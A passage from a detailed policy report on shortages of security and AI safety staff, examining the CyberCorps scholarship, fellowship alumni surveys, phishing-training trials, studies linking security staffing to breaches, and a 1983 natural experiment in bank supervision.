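Senior security engineers, researchers who can set a direction and supervise others, and policy staff with inside knowledge of government look scarce. General entry-level security work and junior safety research look crowded, though the evidence on junior safety research comes from interviews rather than counts of applicants and jobs. A shortage of specialists in protecting AI systems is plausible, but the evidence for it is expert judgement and a modest number of job adverts.

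These shortages affect each other, because today's juniors are the only long-term source of seniors. Suppose each senior researcher supervises *m* juniors, a share *g* of the juniors become senior each year, and a share *d* of the seniors leave the field. If every supervised place is full, the number of seniors grows each year by:

growth rate = *m* × *g* − *d*

In an invented example, a field with three juniors per senior, where 10% of juniors are promoted and 5% of seniors leave each year, grows by 25% a year. Once the junior places are full, doubling the number of people who finish beginners' courses doesn't change that rate. It makes the queue for places longer, though employers may get slightly better recruits from the larger pool.

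Seniors could take on six juniors each instead. That would speed up growth only if it cut the promotion rate by less than half. If thinner supervision meant only 4% of juniors became senior each year, the field would grow by 19% a year, more slowly than before and with twice as many juniors to pay. Nobody has measured these rates in AI safety, so it is unclear how close the field is to the point where adding juniors slows growth. The people MATS interviewed evidently thought they were near it.

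Hiring one experienced person who can supervise opens three more junior places straight away. A funder could get a similar effect by paying for assistants to free up a senior researcher's time. Better information about candidates would also help, because supervisors would spend less time on poor matches. Some employers MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship but would produce less research.

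If AI soon takes over much of the junior work, as these employers expect, *m* could fall, because a senior researcher with good AI tools would need fewer junior staff. The field would then have even fewer places for beginners.

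## What training programmes have been shown to achieve

Since 2001, the US government's CyberCorps scholarship has paid for students' cybersecurity degrees in return for a few years' work in government. For two decades, nearly every graduate found a qualifying job. In 2025, a government hiring freeze left hundreds of graduates looking for posts.

### How CyberCorps works

The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the scholarship with the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. NSF gives grants to universities, which choose students competitively and support them for up to three years. Oregon State University's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service* lists stipends of $27,000 a year for undergraduates and $37,000 for postgraduates, on top of tuition and fees.

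Graduates must then work in a government security job for as long as their scholarship lasted. They have to start within 18 months of graduating, or the scholarship turns into a loan. The programme aims to place at least 70% of them in the federal executive branch. Up to 20% can go to other public bodies, such as state governments, and up to 10% can teach. Agencies can hire them without opening the post to other candidates.

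The CyberCorps programme started with a class of 31 students and had enrolled 6,146 by October 2025, according to NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). The National Security Agency has hired the most graduates, 846. Two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, have hired 61 and 57. So the programme mostly supplies cyber defenders to government, along with a few examiners, rather than staff to frontier AI developers.

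### The placement rate and what it leaves out

NSF reports a placement rate of 95.3% (4,724 of 4,959 graduates). But the 4,959 excludes almost all of the 410 graduates who were still looking for a job. Including them lowers the rate to 88%.

| Year enrolled | Scholarships awarded | Placed by October 2025 | Published placement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 31 | 25 | 81% |
| 2005 | 182 | 166 | 96% |
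| 2010 | 181 | 169 | 96% |
| 2015 | 277 | 258 | 95% |
| 2018 | 339 | 308 | 95% |
| 2019 | 384 | 312 | 92% |
| 2020 | 375 | 258 | 86% |
| 2021 | 364 | 155 | 96% |
| 2022 | 391 | 31 | 92% |

The placement rate was between 92% and 100% for every class that enrolled from 2003 to 2019, then fell to 86% for the class of 2020. The apparent recovery after that isn't believable. NSF lists 155 of the 174 graduates from the 2021 class as placed, which is 89%, not 96%, and lists another 86 people from that class as still looking. The yearly figures add up to 4,056 placements, well short of the stated total, and show 320 members of the 2022 class as still studying. Some of these rows are probably out of date.

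In the older figures, about 81% of graduates who started their first job between 2015 and October 2025 did so within six months of graduating. In a survey of 440 people who had completed their service one to eight years earlier, just over half had stayed in their first position for at least three years.

In an evaluation that OPM completed in 2025, 72% of supervisors said CyberCorps graduates were better employees than other people in similar posts. This doesn't show that the training made them better, because the universities had picked strong students who might have outperformed their colleagues after an ordinary degree.

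### When the government stopped hiring

The job market was already tightening in January 2025, when the programme's annual job fair had 946 students and 72 agency booths, compared with 835 students and 84 booths a year earlier.

In February, agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services began withdrawing job offers, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*. In August, campus organisers learned that the next January fair would not take place. Some students had interned for several terms at CISA, the main civilian cyberdefence agency, but the managers who might have hired them then lost their jobs or left.

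One student at Indiana University already had more than $100,000 of undergraduate debt and now faced another $150,000. About 250 scholars began organising, sharing every suitable vacancy and then all applying for it. OPM advised them to "get creative", but reminded them that jobs with government contractors didn't count, even though contractors do some of the government's security work.

The White House also proposed cutting the programme's funding by 65%, as CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reported. NSF stopped enrolling new scholars that autumn and resumed in January 2026.

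The government tried to limit the damage. In November 2025 OPM promised to extend the deadlines of many graduates at once, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025). OPM said that none of the affected scholars had yet had to start repaying, according to MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown*. Over the summer, 27 universities had given 76 of their scholars paid research work, which helped students who needed an internship but didn't get anyone into a permanent post.

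Early in 2026 CISA invited applications for new roles, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Opens 100 Cyber Roles for Students Through CyberCorps Program*. CISA then cancelled its summer internships after Congress failed to agree on funding for its parent department. CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* reports that this was the second year running that a placement had fallen through for some applicants. An OPM official was nevertheless confident of placing nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months. NSF's published figures stop in October 2025, so they can't show whether those participants were placed.

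### The new AI requirement

In spring 2026, NSF and OPM told universities that they could no longer admit a CyberCorps scholar without describing how that person would learn to combine AI and cybersecurity. The agencies warned by email that students enrolling then would be unemployable in two or three years without a substantial background in AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026).

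The same email said that placing 70% of scholars in federal jobs wasn't realistic in the near term, and suspended the target. An OPM spokesperson then said that placement requirements had not changed, according to CyberScoop's *Trump officials are steering a cybersecurity scholarship program toward AI*. The spokesperson may have meant that each scholar still had to take a government job, but scholars could reasonably find the two statements confusing.

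NSF clarified that students need the AI skills by graduation, not on entry. Universities can provide them through degree courses, research, competitions, certificates or outside courses that carry no academic credit. NSF's funding notice defines the programme's new subject, "CyberAI", as both the use of AI in security work and the security of AI systems, but a student can qualify by learning to detect intrusions with AI, without learning how to protect model weights.

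MeriTalk reported that NSF made the first awards under the new name, CyberAICorps, to 14 colleges and universities in July 2026. Students who start a two- or three-year scholarship this autumn will graduate in 2028 or 2029, so there won't be any placement data before then. The requirement also doesn't help students who have almost finished. One current scholar complained that almost all of their universities had discouraged students from using AI.

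### Training people for posts that don't exist

CyberCorps placements fell between 2024 and 2025 because employers withdrew posts, leaving too few for the graduates. The quality of the degrees can't have collapsed in that time. The placement rate had always depended on the government's willingness to hire as well as on the training, but this was easy to overlook while agencies were hiring almost everyone.

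Agencies stopped hiring the graduates because the administration wanted a smaller federal workforce and because budgets lapsed, not because the graduates were no longer needed.

Stopping and restarting recruitment can also reduce the supply of specialists later. Some participants told CyberScoop they regretted joining the programme. A former White House official told Nextgov/FCW that professors, who have to nominate candidates, may become reluctant to do so. If agencies suddenly want hundreds of recruits in 2028, fewer good students may trust the offer.

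The US government seems to want young staff again. Newhouse (2026) reports in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing* that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has set a goal that at least 33% of external recruits should be early in their careers. Graham (2026) reports in *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000* that the Pentagon closed applications early because it had received so many, and that it planned to offer more places within weeks. The number of applications proves little about the applicants' ability, but it shows that the Pentagon had no shortage of people who wanted to learn.

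Some CyberCorps participants suggested that the government should offer a scholarship only if a job exists at the end of it. This would protect students, but agencies rarely know their budgets three years ahead. The government could also accept a wider range of jobs. University staff who run the grants told CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the government should consider measures of success other than placing every graduate in a federal job, and should deal with long waits for security clearance. If the aim is to reduce systemic risk, a graduate who protects an electricity company may contribute as much as one who protects a federal department.

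### The cost of one more person in post

NSF's figures allow a rough estimate of what CyberCorps pays for each person it adds to government:

cost per additional person = *C* ÷ (*p* × *a*)

Here *C* is the cost of supporting one scholar, *p* is the share of scholars who take a qualifying job, and *a* is the share of that group who wouldn't have taken such a job without the scholarship.

The programme's budget for participating universities was about $63 million in the 2024 financial year, and 477 students enrolled in 2024. If the intake is steady, each year's budget roughly covers the full cost of one year's intake, so *C* is about $132,000 per student. This is plausible, given that the Indiana student expected to owe $150,000.

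Of the 6,146 people who ever enrolled, 621 are still studying. The programme has placed 4,724 of the other 5,525, so *p* is about 86%. This is lower than either placement rate above because it also counts people who dropped out. At this rate, each placement costs about $154,000.

The value of *a* is unknown. Some scholars told CyberScoop that they had always wanted to work for the government, while others said they had never considered it and joined to pay for their education. The table shows the results if a quarter or three-quarters of those placed would have taken a government security job anyway. The bottom row shows the result if a hiring freeze halves the share who find a post.

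| Share placed | A quarter would have joined anyway | Three-quarters would have joined anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 86%, the long-run average | $206,000 | $618,000 |
| 43%, during a severe freeze | $412,000 | $1,236,000 |

The cost triples between the two assumptions, although the placement rate is the same in both.

These figures also leave out the money the government recovers from scholars who repay, which lowers the cost. The true cost per additional worker is higher if some graduates took posts that other qualified people would have filled. Each placement guarantees only a few years of work, and the agency has to pay a salary on top.

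### Why the government can't say which programmes work

CyberCorps is better documented than most cyber workforce programmes. For *Cyber Workforce* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, asked 23 civilian agencies what they did to recruit, train and keep cyber staff. Twenty-two of them reported a total of 129 initiatives. Agencies had evaluated some aspect of the costs, benefits or performance of 13 initiatives, about one in ten. Thirteen agencies had not evaluated any of theirs.

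Even the evaluations that did exist were often weak. The Department of Energy paid bonuses to cyber staff who were likely to leave, then compared departure rates before and after. Across eight critical job types, the rate fell in four, stayed the same in one and rose slightly in three. In a survey, 61% of recipients said the bonus had actively supported their decision to stay. But the department had no similar group without bonuses for comparison, so it couldn't tell how many recipients would have stayed anyway.

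Some agencies only counted activity. The Department of Education recorded 130 visitors to its stand at a CyberCorps job fair, 100 of whom expressed interest in a cyber career at the department. It didn't link those visits to later applications. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission named the three initiatives it thought had helped most, but hadn't assessed whether they worked.

NSF had looked at the benefits and performance of CyberCorps, including where graduates worked and how long they stayed. GAO found no evidence that NSF had assessed the programme's costs, so NSF had apparently not combined its published figures as the calculation above does.

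Some agencies told GAO they had put other workforce planning first, and the Department of Labor said evaluation wasn't the job of its personnel and technology offices. Agencies also lacked basic data. Together they reported at least 4,151 cyber contractors and $5.2 billion in contractor labour costs, or more than $1.2 million per contractor. That figure makes sense only if many agencies knew what they spent on contractors but not how many they had.

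An earlier audit, GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2025), found the same weakness in the five civilian departments with the most cybersecurity employees. All five had tried to deal with problems such as poor recruitment and low budgets, but none had checked whether its efforts worked. The Department of Commerce has agreed to check, and expects to finish by February 2030.

Some of the 116 unevaluated initiatives GAO identified may have been excellent. But without evaluations, the US government can't use its more than two decades of experience training security staff to tell other funders which kinds of training are worth copying.

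### What AI safety programmes know about their alumni

AI safety programmes are smaller and more recent, and most of their evidence comes from asking former participants what they are doing now. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four fellowship programmes and received 72 replies, a 46% response rate. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended or limiting the harm they could do. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

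Adding the two groups gives 78%, but the low response rate makes this figure uncertain. About 56 of roughly 157 alumni said they were doing this work, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. Alumni doing this work were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may well be below 78%. MATS has since checked alumni's public profiles, which avoids some of this problem, and puts the share working on AI safety at about 80%.

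The survey's placement rate falls from 78% to 49% if only people with an employer are counted. The distinction matters because independent researchers may do valuable work, but they have no employer who could give them access to a frontier model or authority over its release.

MATS also asked alumni whether they would have published their research without the programme. But people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and alumni may feel grateful to a programme that paid them. MATS rejects many more applicants than it accepts, and some of those it narrowly rejects go on to work in AI safety anyway. Comparing alumni's careers with those of narrowly rejected applicants would be a better way to measure the programme's effect.

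BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses for newcomers, reported in 2024 that the share of participants from its 2022 alignment course who worked on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%. The rise is large for a cheap part-time course, but some of it would have happened without BlueDot. People often take a course like this because they have already decided to change careers, and the field was growing quickly in those two years.

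Intensive courses in AI security are newer still, so even a complete record of their alumni would mostly show first jobs. It is too early to tell which alumni will become the senior engineers that employers find hardest to recruit.

CyberCorps graduates had a legal duty to take a particular kind of job, and agencies could hire them without competition. MATS fellows have no such duty, so a high placement rate is better evidence of their commitment to the field. But because supervisors are so scarce, a fellow who finds a place may displace somebody else.

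### Where training has faced a proper trial

No published trial appears to have offered professional security training to a random half of a group of qualified people and then compared the two halves' later work or the number of incidents at their employers. The best trials of security training tested a much more modest kind, which teaches ordinary staff not to click on links in fraudulent (phishing) emails.

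*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest studies of phishing training. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of several kinds of training. Employees who fell for an email immediately saw a lesson, unless they were in the control group.

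On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, or about 17 fewer failures for every 1,000 employees who receive a phishing email. The wording of the email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy.

A difference of 1.7 percentage points does little to protect an organisation when an attacker needs only one victim. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 employees has a 10% chance of falling for an email. The chance that at least one falls for it is 99.997%. If training cuts each employee's chance to 8.3%, the chance of at least one victim is still 99.98%. Limiting what an attacker can do with one stolen password would help much more.

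All employees also had to take an annual security course. Those who had completed it recently were no less likely to fail than those who had completed it long before. This part of the study wasn't randomised, so it is weaker evidence, but a useful course should have made recent participants at least somewhat less likely to fail.

The results were poor partly because people barely looked at the lessons. In most cases they spent less than a minute on the page, and many closed it at once. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but the training may not be the cause, because employees chose whether to finish and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Alumni surveys have the same problem, since the people who complete a fellowship were also the most determined to join the field.

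*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports even less encouraging results from an earlier 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of a large company. Showing a lesson to people who clicked on a phishing email didn't make them more resistant, and in some cases seemed to make them more likely to click again. Giving employees a button to report suspicious emails worked better, because the company could use early reports from a few people to protect everyone else.

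Training specialists may still be useful, since a two-year degree or three months of supervised research is very different from a minute on a web page. Specialists have also chosen security as a career, whereas ordinary employees have other work to do. But companies bought phishing training for years because it seemed obviously useful, and only large randomised trials showed how little it achieved. The case for longer courses now rests on the same kind of intuition, and they cost much more per person.

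A trial of specialist training would be feasible where a programme has more suitable applicants than places, as the Pentagon's apprenticeship probably did. Organisers could reject anyone unsuitable, admit the few outstanding candidates directly, and hold a lottery for the remaining places. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 60% in the share working in security a year later, they would need about 170 lottery winners and 170 losers. Many AI safety fellowships are too small to do this with one intake, but they could combine several.

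Such a trial would show how many people a programme moves into the field, the unknown that tripled the cost of CyberCorps. It would need to be far larger to show whether those people prevented serious incidents, because even a badly defended organisation can go years without one.

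## Whether more security staff means fewer breaches

Serious breaches are rare at any one company, but common enough across thousands of companies to study. Researchers have used such data to examine whether security tools and expert directors prevent breaches, and whom companies hire after one. None of these studies appears to have isolated the effect of having more or better security staff.

Simply comparing companies that have had breaches with those that haven't is no substitute. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) matched about 200 million American online job adverts from 2010 to 2020 with public records of data breaches. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's averages.

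| | Companies with no recorded breach | Companies with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 87,628 | 1,435 |
| Job adverts a month, all kinds | 10.6 | 129.2 |
| Security-related adverts a month | 0.30 | 3.17 |
| Security-related share of adverts | 2.8% | 2.5% |

The job adverts don't show whether hiring security staff prevents breaches, or whether breached companies neglected security. Breached companies advertised over ten times as many security jobs, but they are mostly large, and large companies advertise more jobs of every kind and have more for attackers to steal. Security jobs made up a slightly smaller share of breached companies' adverts, but using shares doesn't fully correct for size. Baksy and Caratelli find that the share of security staff in the workforce rises steeply with company size.

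Breach records are also incomplete. Bana and colleagues note that the vast majority of breaches go undetected and unreported, and better-staffed companies are likely to find more of theirs.

### Whom companies hire after a breach

Breaches also increase security hiring, and Bana and colleagues measured by how much. They compared each company's job adverts in the six months before and after its first breach became public with adverts at companies that had no recorded breach. Because the companies had their breaches at different times (a *staggered* difference-in-differences design), a general boom in technology hiring in one year can't easily explain the result.

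After a breach, the chance that a company advertised a security job in a given month rose by 2.1 percentage points. Breached companies advertised such jobs in about 25% of months on average, so this is a relative increase of roughly 8%. The increase grew from 1.3 points in the first three months to 3.4 points in the next three.

The breaches probably caused the extra adverts. The increase was 3.6 points after hacks and card fraud, but companies that had lost paper files or portable devices didn't advertise more security jobs. Adverts for unrelated jobs didn't increase either.

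Companies also tried to limit the damage to their reputations. Their chance of advertising a legal or public relations job rose by 2.1 percentage points, and the final version of the study, published in 2025, found that they often recruited public relations staff before security staff. It estimated that the average breached company became willing to spend an extra $61,961 a year on wages for security, legal and public relations staff combined.

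When a breach attracted a lot of news coverage, the chance that the company advertised a security job rose by 6.6 percentage points, while adverts for legal and public relations jobs did not increase significantly. Like the British evidence on fines, this suggests that companies hire more specialists when they have more to lose by neglecting security.

An effect this small can't explain why breached companies advertise ten times as many security jobs. Breaches do lead companies to advertise more of these jobs, but company size probably distorts simple comparisons more. The study counts adverts rather than hires, leaves out outside contractors, and includes some fairly general IT jobs, such as database administrators. Most importantly, it doesn't follow the companies long enough to show whether the new staff prevented another breach.

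Companies may be starting to spend on security before they are attacked. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that 64% of breached organisations planned to raise security spending because of the breach. When researchers went back to many of these organisations in May 2026, 85% planned to raise spending after learning what frontier AI models could do in cyberattacks. If they follow through, later studies could more easily distinguish spending that prevents breaches from spending that follows them.

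### Security measures at Israeli companies

The best attempt to separate cause from effect concerns security measures, not staff. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a mandatory official survey of companies in Israel. Companies reported which of 20 measures they used, such as encryption and two-factor login, and whether they had handled a cyberattack in the past 12 months. In a simple comparison, companies were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have handled an attack for each extra measure they used.

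The researchers then used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects attacks only by changing how many measures a company has. Their variable was whether a company said it had fully implemented security guidance that the government issued in 2017, well before the attacks. They limited the analysis to the 993 companies that knew about the guidance.

The 384 companies that had fully implemented it used 1.1 more measures on average than the rest. Of these companies, 42% had handled an attack, compared with 49% of the others. If the extra measures explain the whole 7-point gap, each one lowers the chance of an attack by about 6 points. Adjusting for size, industry and use of the internet reduces this estimate to 4.7 points. For large companies that sold online and used cloud services, the researchers estimated that adopting six basic measures would cut the chance of an attack from 80%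 to 42%.

That last result extrapolates far from a small gap between two groups of companies. It is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the six measures runs from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5.

The instrument has a more basic weakness. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign that a company is vigilant, and assume that vigilance affects attacks only through the measures on the list. But a company that works through more than 140 pages of guidance may also employ better security staff. If so, part of the effect attributed to the tools is due to the staff. The survey also counted failed attacks that a company had to handle, so the result isn't a breach rate.

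The study is still reasonable evidence that good security practice reduces trouble from ordinary attackers. It can't show how much of the benefit would remain if fewer or less skilled people ran the same tools.

### Tools that hospitals may have bought for show

Some organisations may buy security tools without using them properly. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and counted how many security technologies each one used, from firewalls to fingerprint scanners. Hospitals with more of these technologies were more likely to have breaches, and the result was much the same when the researchers varied the timing to test for reverse causation.

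The researchers explain this by distinguishing *substantive* adoption, where a hospital builds security into its daily work, from *symbolic* adoption, where it mainly wants to look responsible. A symbolic adopter might install a system without connecting it to its other systems or training employees to use it. Among the hospitals they called symbolic adopters, those with more technologies had a chance of a breach that kept rising over the years. Among substantive adopters, that chance levelled off after 2006. Larger hospitals, teaching hospitals and members of bigger hospital groups were more likely to be substantive adopters.

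If this is right, it strengthens the case for specialists, because somebody has to make a tool part of daily work. But Angst and colleagues never observed how hospitals used their tools. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how each hospital's breach record changed over time, then interpreted the groups as symbolic and substantive adopters. So the finding that symbolic adopters had worsening records is partly a result of how the model formed the groups. Small, old or for-profit hospitals might also have more breaches for reasons unrelated to symbolic adoption, such as outdated equipment.

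The breach count is also debatable. When a hospital group had a breach, the researchers counted it against every hospital in the group, because most hospitals shared patient databases. They found 515 hospitals with breaches between 2005 and 2010, while an earlier study by Kwon and Johnson found 234 using the same data sources. According to Gandal and colleagues, that earlier study found that hospitals that invested in security before a breach were less likely to have one later. The timing of the investment may therefore matter, as well as how seriously a hospital takes security.

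### Directors with IT degrees

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, an anonymous manuscript, comes closer to measuring people's skills by using the share of directors with an IT-related degree at each of 3,811 American public companies from 2010 to 2021. Companies with a higher share had fewer phishing incidents, fewer cases of unauthorised access, and fewer attacks through misconfigured security settings. A one-percentage-point increase in the share was associated with 5.5% to 7.5% fewer of these incidents, depending on the type. The main results showed no significant link between the share and malware or the total number of breaches.

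The evidence on losses is also mixed. Companies with more IT-educated directors had fewer records exposed, and their phishing incidents cost less, but the total cost of all their breaches wasn't significantly lower. The manuscript also counts a year without a breach as having no exposed records and no costs, so lower losses might reflect fewer breaches rather than better containment.

Companies that appoint IT experts to their boards may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers again used an instrument, the local supply of such directors. A company should find it easier to appoint one if many already sit on boards in its home state, especially after the state has required companies to disclose breaches and boards have begun to worry about security. If local supply affects breaches only by changing who joins the board, it can help correct for these differences.

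But local supply probably affects breaches in other ways. A state with many IT-educated directors is likely to have many skilled security engineers too, who could prevent breaches regardless of who is on the board. Disclosure laws also directly change which breaches become public. States passed these laws between 2002 and 2018, according to Bana and colleagues, so this sample offers no before-and-after comparison for states that acted before 2010.

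A bigger problem is that IT-educated directors are rare, making up 0.1% of directors on average. If a typical board has ten members, only about 220 of the 22,106 company-years in the sample (one company observed for one year), or 1%, had such a director. The table shows how many of those company-years should include each kind of incident if the directors made no difference.

| Type of incident | Share of all company-years affected | Expected among 220 company-years |
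|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.3% | 0.7 |
| Misconfiguration | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| Unauthorised access | 0.4% | 0.9 |
| Malware | 0.5% | 1.1 |

If fewer than one phishing incident was expected in a group, chance alone could easily produce none. The manuscript's simplest estimates imply a similar result, with almost no incidents of the first three types for a board where one director in ten is IT-educated. The manuscript's industry figures suggest that these directors may be somewhat more common than 0.1%, but even with three times as many such company-years, only about two phishing incidents would be expected. The results are therefore much less convincing than their reported statistical significance suggests.

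A degree is also a poor measure of expertise. *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of how boards oversee security, found that just under 15% of 1,000 companies disclosed having a director with cybersecurity expertise. Many of the boards that the manuscript treats as having no IT expert may therefore have had a director who learned about security at work.

Directors approve budgets, question executives and decide what the company takes seriously, but they aren't security staff and don't configure servers or investigate alerts. The researchers found that companies with IT-educated directors used more security terms in their annual reports, but found no sign that these companies spent more on IT. If these directors help, it is probably by making managers pay attention to security.

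Other research on leaders reached similar conclusions. *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found fewer reported breaches between 2005 and 2017 at companies whose chief executives had IT expertise. *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the researchers who conducted the field study, concluded that boards without security expertise tend to oversee security for show, even when they follow recommended practices. These findings fit the view that specialists need informed leaders, but they don't show how many specialists a company needs.

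### What IBM's cost estimates can show

IBM's widely quoted estimates relate security staffing to the cost of a breach. In an article for IBM, *The cybersecurity skills gap contributed to a USD 1.76 million increase*, Elgan reports that in 2022 breaches cost organisations with too few security staff $550,000 more than those with enough. In 2024, IBM linked staff shortages to an extra $1.76 million per breach.

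The article's title wrongly implies that the average cost of a breach rose by $1.76 million. The average rose by about $440,000 (10%) in 2024, to $4.88 million. The $1.76 million must be the difference in cost between organisations with and without a serious shortage of security staff.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, based on 602 organisations that all had one. Without organisations that avoided breaches, the sample can't show whether more staff would have prevented a breach. It could even understate the value of staff, because if good staff stop the easy attacks, the remaining breaches at well-staffed organisations will be the difficult and expensive ones.

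But there are reasons to think the estimates are too high. They come from interviews, and a manager explaining an expensive breach may rather blame a lack of staff than a bad decision. IBM also sells security products and services. In 2024 it associated simpler computer systems with savings of $1.64 million and extensive use of AI with savings of $1.9 million. Together with the $1.76 million for staffing, these come to $5.3 million, more than the cost of an average breach. The same well-run organisations probably account for much of all three savings.

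IBM associated retaining and training staff with savings of $259,000 per breach, only about a seventh of its figure for staff shortages.

Surveys in which organisations blame a past breach on a lack of skills show what managers believe went wrong, but not whether a more skilled team would have prevented the breach.

### How far the evidence reaches

The direct evidence that more security staff prevent breaches is very weak. The evidence that good security measures help is better, though still imprecise, and skilled people presumably have to choose and maintain those measures. Mohsin, Salam and colleagues have outlined a study of how a company's security knowledge affects its chance of a breach, but their outline contains no results.

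A convincing study would need several years of staffing records and a natural experiment. The US government's 2025 hiring freeze might be one, if some agencies could keep recruiting security staff and all agencies kept comparable incident records. There has already been a natural experiment in bank supervision, but it affected government examiners rather than security staff.

Even a good study of ordinary companies would reveal little about a state trying to steal model weights. Public breach records exist mostly because American laws make organisations report the loss of personal data. A spy who copied a model's weights might expose no personal data and would try to leave no trace, so the theft might never appear in those records.

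The attackers also behave differently, because a criminal who meets a competent security team can look for an easier victim, while a state that wants a particular developer's model has to get it from that developer. The six basic measures in the Israeli study mostly resemble the lower levels of RAND's scale, and RAND doesn't expect those levels to stop leading state agencies.

At a frontier developer, one engineer who blocks a way to steal a model's weights could prevent far more harm than a whole security team at an ordinary company. But anyone deciding whether to train such engineers has to rely on technical judgements like RAND's, which identify the skills a defence needs but don't estimate how many thefts it would stop.

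## What happened when bank examiners disappeared

In September 1983, the office that supervised savings banks in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37, including the division's chief, resigned rather than relocate. Almost all of the other 11 were clerical staff or junior assistants. Only two field supervisors made the move, and they divided nearly 500 savings banks between them.

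*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017; final version 2021) used the move as a natural experiment, because it removed the people who oversaw these banks but left the rules unchanged. Kandrac and Schlusche work at the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks, so they have some interest in finding that supervision works. But their study comes much closer than the research on security staff to testing whether the number of specialists affects risk.

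### Why the office lost its staff

American savings banks, often called thrifts, took insured deposits and lent most of the money to home buyers. By 1980 they held about half of all US mortgages. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks lent money to the thrifts in their districts and supervised them.

The experiment is credible mainly because the move had nothing to do with how the district's thrifts were performing. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress blocked the move until their influence weakened. The official reason for choosing Dallas was its better transport links. A government survey found that the thrifts neither clearly favoured nor opposed the move.

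The office didn't mean to lose its supervisors either. Its president had warned that their skills were "not routinely available in any job market." But the move came only a few months after the national board approved it, and the relocation packages were poor.

Replacing the supervisors was slow, and normal oversight took about two years to return. The Reagan administration ordered staff cuts at the end of 1983, which discouraged recruitment, and the district needed an exemption to hire more examiners. In the 1984 financial year, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share.

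Examiners worked for the national board in Washington and checked thrifts' accounts for technical breaches of the rules. They couldn't judge what a loan was worth or ask a thrift to correct anything. Supervisors worked for the regional office and could assess the quality of a thrift's loans and managers, and press its directors to fix problems. The national board could order a thrift to stop a dangerous practice or remove its managers, but it preferred supervisors to negotiate an agreement.

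Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) says the district lost almost all its examiners, but most of those who left were supervisors. The move still disrupted examinations. A 2018 draft by Kandrac and Schlusche reports that examinations per thrift fell by 28% the following year, while the national average held steady. Total examination time fell even more, because most of the remaining examinations lasted only part of a day instead of several days.

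### How the thrifts responded

Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had given thrifts much more freedom to make risky property investments. Thrifts could lend more for commercial buildings, land and construction, and invest more in subsidiaries that developed property. Most thrift managers had little experience in this business. Kandrac and Schlusche measured risk as the share of each thrift's assets in these investments.

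They then used difference-in-differences to compare the district's thrifts with those elsewhere from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. They included only federally chartered thrifts, about 170 in the district, because these all followed the same national rules.

At the end of 1982, risky property investments made up 9.8% of thrifts' assets in the district and 7.3% elsewhere. The two shares moved in parallel until the office relocated, and then the district's rose sharply. On average over the next year and a half, it rose by 5 percentage points more than the share elsewhere, or about 3.3 points after adjusting for local economic conditions and the thrifts' finances. By the end of 1985, the estimated effect had passed 7 points.

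Those increases were dangerous because thrifts had little capital to absorb losses. In the mid-1980s, a thrift with $100 million in assets had, on average, about $3.5 million of capital as regulators measured it. If it made an extra $7 million of risky loans and lost half of that money, its capital would be gone. By a stricter measure, average capital was below $1 million, so losing a seventh of the extra loans would wipe it out.

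The district's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster than the others over roughly two years, yet their reported capital rose slightly as a share of assets, which made them appear to be getting safer. The increase came from items that regulators counted as capital but that wouldn't help much in a crisis, such as goodwill and postponed losses. Without these items, capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other thrifts.

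### Could oil explain the results?

Texas and Louisiana depended heavily on oil, and Texas also had a property boom, so local conditions could have encouraged risky lending even if every supervisor had stayed. To test this, Kandrac and Schlusche compared groups of thrifts.

| Comparison | Extra rise in risky investments (% of assets) | After adjusting for local conditions and finances |
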